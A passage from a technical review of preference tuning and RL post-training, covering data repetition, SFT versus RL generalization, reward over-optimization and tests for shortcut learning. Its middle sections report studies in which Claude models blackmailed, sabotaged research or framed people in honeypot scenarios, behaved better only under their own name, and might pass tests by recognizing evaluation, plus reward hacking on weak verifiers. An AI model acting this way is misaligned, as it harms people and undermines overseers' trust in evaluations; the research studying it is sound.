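*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tests the effect of repeating data under a fixed data budget, a comparison that preference tuning still lacks. It divided a set of math problems into smaller subsets with the same mix of difficulty, then repeated each subset until every run had processed the same total amount of data. All runs ordered the problems from easy to hard. Final test loss depended mainly on the total number of updates and did not get significantly worse with up to 25 repeats.

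Using each prompt 25 times thus did no clear harm, while in *Beyond Prompt Count*, four passes over the same sampled answers lowered scores in one setting. The papers used different training methods, so the comparison is rough, but the difference fits the idea that new answers keep a repeated prompt informative.

Comparisons after a single epoch can also be misleading because some runs learn the answer format sooner than others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models for 15 epochs with verifiers, reward models or both. After one epoch, scores on a coding test ranged from 7.3 to 73.2, mostly because of this difference in learning the format. From the fifth epoch on, the runs had similar scores in code and math.

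### Does reinforcement learning generalize where SFT memorizes?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the new rule. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right. The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation.

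The table shows performance under the changed rules, as the percentage of card games solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More SFT clearly damaged the model's ability to follow a new rule. The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller, and in the card game the model still failed about 85% of the time. These gains also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. With the same amount of computation, the model's performance on the text card game improved by 6.0 points when it could make ten attempts, but by 0.5 points when it could make one.

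"Memorizes" is also a loose description of the result. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-copies of training examples, but these tests measure accuracy under a new rule. A model that always counts a king as 10 has learned a rule that works on any new hand under the training conditions. By the definitions used for preference data, what it learned is a shortcut, and the principle would be to follow the rule given in the prompt.

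Reinforcement learning did not always avoid the shortcut. When it started from a model with too much SFT, the policy kept applying the training rule and did not recover. Reinforcement learning also failed without any SFT, because the base model's rambling answers received no useful reward.

Later work questions whether the training method is the main cause. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match or beat reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues found that their model got better at competition math after SFT on a number game much like this one, which is another reason to doubt that SFT only memorizes.

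### A checkable answer and a learned preference

A program that compares a final answer with a key applies the same test however far the policy has moved from its starting point. A reward model may become less reliable as the policy moves, so Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable when a reward model supplies the reward. A correct-or-incorrect reward also has a maximum, and under GRPO a prompt that the policy always answers correctly stops affecting the reward gradient. A reward model can nearly always score one answer slightly above another, so the same prompt can keep pushing the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

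Checkable rewards are still incomplete. The check on the sail problem covered only the final number, so the model earned full reward for an answer full of nonsense. The Dafny project also reports signs of over-optimization late in training and warns that higher verifier rewards don't by themselves show that the model has improved at verification.

Wang and colleagues also tested an incorrect reward by changing the answer key for the sail problem to 4, a wrong answer that the untrained model sometimes gave. The model learned to give that answer, and its best MATH500 score was 57.0%. When the key was so far off that the model never guessed it, the score was 64.4%, close to the result of training with no reward. The wrong reward did more damage when the policy could earn it. Many reward-model errors, such as a preference for longer answers, are easy to exploit, and each time a prompt is repeated,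 the policy has another chance to do so.

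## Testing whether a model learned the principle behind the labels

Chu and colleagues could tell whether a model followed the rule in its prompt because they knew the rule and could change it. For most preference labels, nobody writes down the principle, so developers must infer what a model learned from the kinds of new examples it gets right. The table lists six tests, roughly from least to most demanding, using the village example, in which labelers prefer answers that admit uncertainty. Each row gives something a model might have learned if it passes every test up to that row and then fails.

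| Test | What a model that fails here may have learned |
|---|---|
| New pairs from the same source | The training pairs themselves |
| New prompts | Facts about the training prompts, such as that nobody knows the bridge's date |
| Answers from unseen models | Which model's style usually won |
| Unseen labelers | The tastes of the people who labeled the data |
| Pairs with the shortcut reversed | Length |
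| New situations, same principle | Admitting uncertainty about village history and nothing else |

This order of difficulty is only rough. A model might generalize to answers from unfamiliar models and still depend on its labelers' tastes, so passing a harder test doesn't make the easier ones unnecessary.

### New pairs and new prompts

Testing on held-out pairs from the same source reveals when a model has only memorized its training pairs, provided the held-out pairs are really new. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) assigned each pair to training or testing by a hash, a number computed from the text of the prompt and both answers, so identical pairs always land on the same side. But two pairs with the same prompt and chosen answer get different hashes if their rejected answers differ, so one can end up in training and the other in the test set. A ranking like InstructGPT's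 produces many such pairs. Splitting the data by prompt avoids this.

RewardBench 2 uses mostly new prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased messages from real users to chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The drop can't all be attributed to the new prompts, because most questions now set the right answer against three wrong ones instead of one. A model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would win all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

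The scores for separate domains are more informative. The best model in the published ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the on-topic answer over off-topic ones 98.4% of the time, but picked the answer that obeyed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", only 66.3% of the time. Programs check whether answers obey these instructions, so the correct label doesn't depend on opinion. A low score could still mean either that the reward model gives too little weight to exact instructions or that it can't detect which answer follows them.

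### Unseen models and unseen labelers

Verhoeven and colleagues found on PRISM that a reward model can do well on new prompts partly by recognizing which language model wrote each answer. PRISM includes answers from 21 language models, so a developer could check for this by training on pairs written by 15 of them and testing on pairs written by the other six. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models, but that variety is not enough, because a given reward model may have trained on answers from some of the same ones.

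Passing this test shows that a reward model can judge answers from unfamiliar models. It may still rely on something that good answers from all these models share, such as length.

Accuracy on unseen labelers is harder to interpret, because a drop can mean that the new labelers have different preferences. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues were about 3 percentage points less accurate on labelers whose data they had not been trained on. To interpret this drop, a developer needs to know how often the two groups agree on the same pairs. Even a small drop is weak evidence that a model learned the principle behind the labels if both groups have the same bias. For example, if both groups tend to pick the longer answer, a model that scores length will do about equally well on both.

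### Reversing the shortcut

Pairs in which the shortcut favors the wrong answer test for that shortcut directly. They can also show how much of a margin comes from it, which matters when training is repeated, because extra epochs tend to enlarge all margins. Suppose that the average margin on training pairs is the sum of a part $P$ from the principle, a part $S$ from the shortcut and a part $M$ from memory of the pairs. If the training pairs follow the shortcut, then on matched sets of pairs

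$$m_{\text{train}} = P + S + M, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = P + S, \qquad m_{\text{reversed}} = P - S$$

and therefore

$$P = \frac{m_{\text{new}} + m_{\text{reversed}}}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{reversed}}}{2}, \qquad M = m_{\text{train}} - m_{\text{new}}$$

If the average margin is 3.0 on training pairs where the shortcut agrees with the principle, 2.0 on new pairs where they agree, and 0.4 on new pairs where they conflict, then the principle contributes 1.2, the shortcut 0.8 and memory 1.0. If further epochs double all three margins, the shortcut still supplies 40% of the margin on new pairs where the two agree, so the model has become more confident without changing what it relies on. If the margins become 6.0, 4.0 and 0, the shortcut's share rises to 50%. Real contributions may not add up this neatly, but even a rough version of this calculation would distinguish inflated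 margins from growing reliance on a shortcut.

A reversed pair tests only for shortcuts that somebody thought of, but ties can reveal others. RewardBench 2 has 102 questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, that have several equally good answers. The principle gives no reason to prefer "red" to "green", so a large gap between their scores must come from something else. Malik and colleagues check that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap among the correct ones. The test doesn't identify the feature responsible, but a developer can then look for it.

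Changing an irrelevant detail can test a policy too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model sabotaged the research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is acceptable, so some of the model's good behavior depended on a surface feature of the prompt.

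### New situations governed by the same principle

The hardest test keeps the principle and changes nearly everything else. Kutasov and colleagues used it to compare ways of stopping Claude from misbehaving in honeypots, test scenarios built to tempt a model. In three of these, an AI could advance a strong goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on example answers rather than preference pairs and measured how often it misbehaved.

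| Training data | Tokens | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, AI behaves well and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | not reported | 19% |

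In the second row, all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed the right behavior in a situation much like the test, yet misbehavior fell by only a third. To get the better examples in the third row, the researchers added instructions about ethics to the prompt when generating the answers, then removed those instructions before training. Both sets showed the same choice but differed in how much the answers explained why it was right.

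In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. These examples look much less like the honeypots, but training on them worked as well as training on the largest honeypot set, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a broader automated audit. Training on honeypots lowered misbehavior on honeypots but not on the held-out audit measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the misbehavior no longer shows up on honeypots, though most of the problem remains. They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on synthetic honeypots. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such honeypots.

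The last row of the table shows that advice data alone was not enough. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the model hardly improved. The researchers don't describe rewriting the honeypot answers this way, so the advice data may have worked better partly because its answers were better and partly because the situation was different. Either way, its advantage is evidence against the idea that a model learns a principle best from many examples close to the test.

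The researchers also tried choosing honeypot answers by the score of their preference model, the reward model they used for RLHF. This worked even worse than choosing answers in which the AI simply behaved well. They believe the preference model was poor at judging right behavior in these scenarios. Nearly all safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats in which the AI used no tools. A reward model can evidently work well in chat and fail when the same values apply to an AI acting on its own.

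### Documents that state the principle

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text about the principle before the usual chat examples. They generated fictional stories about AIs that behave well and documents that discuss the constitution. They expected this to work partly because training on some traits of a character had brought out the rest in an earlier auditing experiment. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

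A model could memorize such documents without acting on them. To check, the researchers compared several models' scores on factual questions about the constitution with their behavior. Models that recalled more also answered open questions about values better and did better on the blackmail test. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have raised all the scores, so the correlation doesn't show that recall leads to good behavior. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, having learned to describe Claude better than to apply that description to themselves.

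OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much less transfer. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs make the right choice. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AIs make the wrong choice, and a third copy got neither set. All three then went through the same math and code training, with no safety training.

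On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly did about equally well, and both matched or beat the third. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

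The second copy is a control that the constitution experiments lacked. Since documents about bad AIs also raised some scores, OpenAI suggests that such documents may help by making the topic of alignment more prominent. That could also explain some of the gain from Anthropic's documents, but not the difference between honeypot answers with and without reasons. OpenAI's documents describe choices in particular scenarios, while many of Anthropic's explain a character and its values.

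Transfer is possible but unreliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that improve scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery, also helped on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn audits. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which shows that they carry over to other models but doesn't show that any one model learned a broader rule.

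A model may pass in new situations because it recognizes that it is being tested, rather than because it learned the principle. OpenAI leaves this possibility for future work. The model's written reasoning may not show why it passed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works on inspecting models' internal activity directly.

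### Inferring the principle from pairs

Developers can also try to recover the principle from the labels and write it down. Krishnan and colleagues call this spec learning. A language model reads 20 preference pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. The method merges similar rules, tests them on held-out pairs, and ranks them by how often they apply and how often they are right. Another model turns the top-ranked rules into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words, which accompanies every request. The model that answers users keeps its original parameters.

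The researchers compared this with DPO trained on up to 1,000 pairs for three epochs, using LoRA and a β of 0.1. Both methods started from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. For most datasets, a separate language model, GLM-5.1, judged answers to 100 held-out prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won.

| Dataset | Specification against untuned model | DPO against untuned model | Specification against DPO |
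|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 66 | 71 | 83 |
| Code with planted bugs | 71 | 67 | 82 |
| Correcting misconceptions | 64 | 61 | 80 |
| Math reasoning | 78 | 79 | 75 |
| Secure code | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| Therapy responses | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| HH, helpfulness | 55 | 70 | 58 |

The written specification won every direct comparison with DPO, although its lead on HH was within the margin of error. When each method is compared with the untuned model, the two are about equal on the first six datasets, but DPO is clearly better on HH. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the HH result to the variety of requests in that dataset, which no short list of rules can cover. DPO isn't limited in this way because what the model learns doesn't have to be written down as rules.

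The columns are hard to reconcile. If each method had a single level of quality, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the Stack Exchange results against the untuned model would imply that the specification beats DPO 44% of the time, but it won 83%. The judge may have applied different criteria in different comparisons. For 13% to 25% of prompts, depending on the dataset, its three verdicts formed a circle, with each answer beating one and losing to another. The rate on HH was 25%, the same as coin flips would produce. In an earlier trial on HH with a different judge, the specification won only 29% of comparisons with DPO. It is safer to conclude that 20 pairs and a good prompt can compete with DPO in narrow domains than that they beat it.

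Win rates also depended heavily on wording, so they don't measure only whether the rules are correct. Over five datasets, specifications written as a flowing description of a character won 70% of comparisons with DPO, while numbered lists made from the same rules won 47%. In a more direct check, a judge counted how many of the rules each answer in a held-out pair followed and predicted that the answer following more would win. Its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 77.3% without the rules, which means the judge already had most of the information in the rules. Most of the gain came from secure code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%, and on two of the five datasets the rules made the predictions slightly worse.

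A 300-word specification can't store a thousand labels, so this method largely avoids memorizing pairs. It can still produce shortcuts, since "prefer the longer answer" would also fit the village labels. But a person can read that rule and delete it, which nobody can do with a shortcut spread over a network's parameters. Krishnan and colleagues ran DPO for only three epochs, so their comparison can't show whether one epoch or ten would have narrowed the gap.

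### An experiment that would isolate repetition

An experiment on repetition needs to vary the number of epochs and the number of distinct pairs separately. The next table shows the number of updates for each combination at 32 pairs per update.

| Distinct pairs | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 64 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 94 | 375 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 12,000 | 375 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
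| 48,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 |
| 192,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 | 384,000 |

Moving right along a row increases both repeats and training time, as most existing studies do. Comparing the four cells with 6,000 updates keeps the number of updates fixed. With a constant learning rate, researchers could fill each row with a single run by saving a copy of the model after 1, 4, 16 and 64 epochs. They would need to repeat this at several learning rates, because the best number of epochs in the RewardBench 2 sweep depended on the rate.

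The labels should follow a principle that a program can check, for example that the better answer stays within the prompt's word limit. The researchers would then plant an unrelated shortcut, such as bullet points. In one version of the data, the chosen answer would have the bullet points in 50% of pairs, so they wouldn't help predict the label. In other versions, it would have them in 70% or 90%. At 90%, a model trained for 64 epochs on 3,000 pairs trains on 300 exceptions 64 times each, while a model trained once on 192,000 pairs trains on 19,200 exceptions once each. Both train on exceptions 19,200 times, so any difference in how much they rely on bullet points comes from repetition and the loss of variety that goes with it.

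The experiment would then run all six tests on each saved model. Several language models would write the answers, and answers from some of these models would appear only in the tests. Simulated labelers could share the main principle but differ in minor tastes, and some labelers would also appear only in the tests. For the last test, the prompts could state kinds of constraint that never occurred in training. The three-part calculation above would show whether extra epochs add to memory, to the shortcut or to the principle. With DPO, a program could also count how many of the policy's own answers obey the constraint, which avoids using a language model as judge. Stating the principle in the untuned model's prompt would show how well a model can do without having to learn it from labels.

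Existing work fills only parts of this design.

| Study | Training compared | Missing from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One epoch, four epochs, and one epoch on four times as many pairs | Planted shortcut, tests beyond the gold score |
| Malik and colleagues | One to three epochs on about 80,000 or 270,000 pairs | Fixed budget, known principle |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | One and three epochs, data split by user | Fixed budget, planted shortcut |
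| Tunstall and colleagues | One and three epochs of DPO on about 64,000 pairs | Fixed budget, known principle |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Three epochs of DPO on up to 1,000 pairs | Any other number of epochs |

Gao and colleagues come closest, since two of their runs had the same number of updates. Moya and colleagues supply the reversed test that these studies lack, but did not compare numbers of epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues ran the fixed-budget comparison only for demonstrations. A small first version for preference pairs could compare training on 3,000 pairs for 64 epochs with training on 192,000 pairs for one, each with the shortcut at 50% and at 90%. This would take four runs of 6,000 updates for each random seed.
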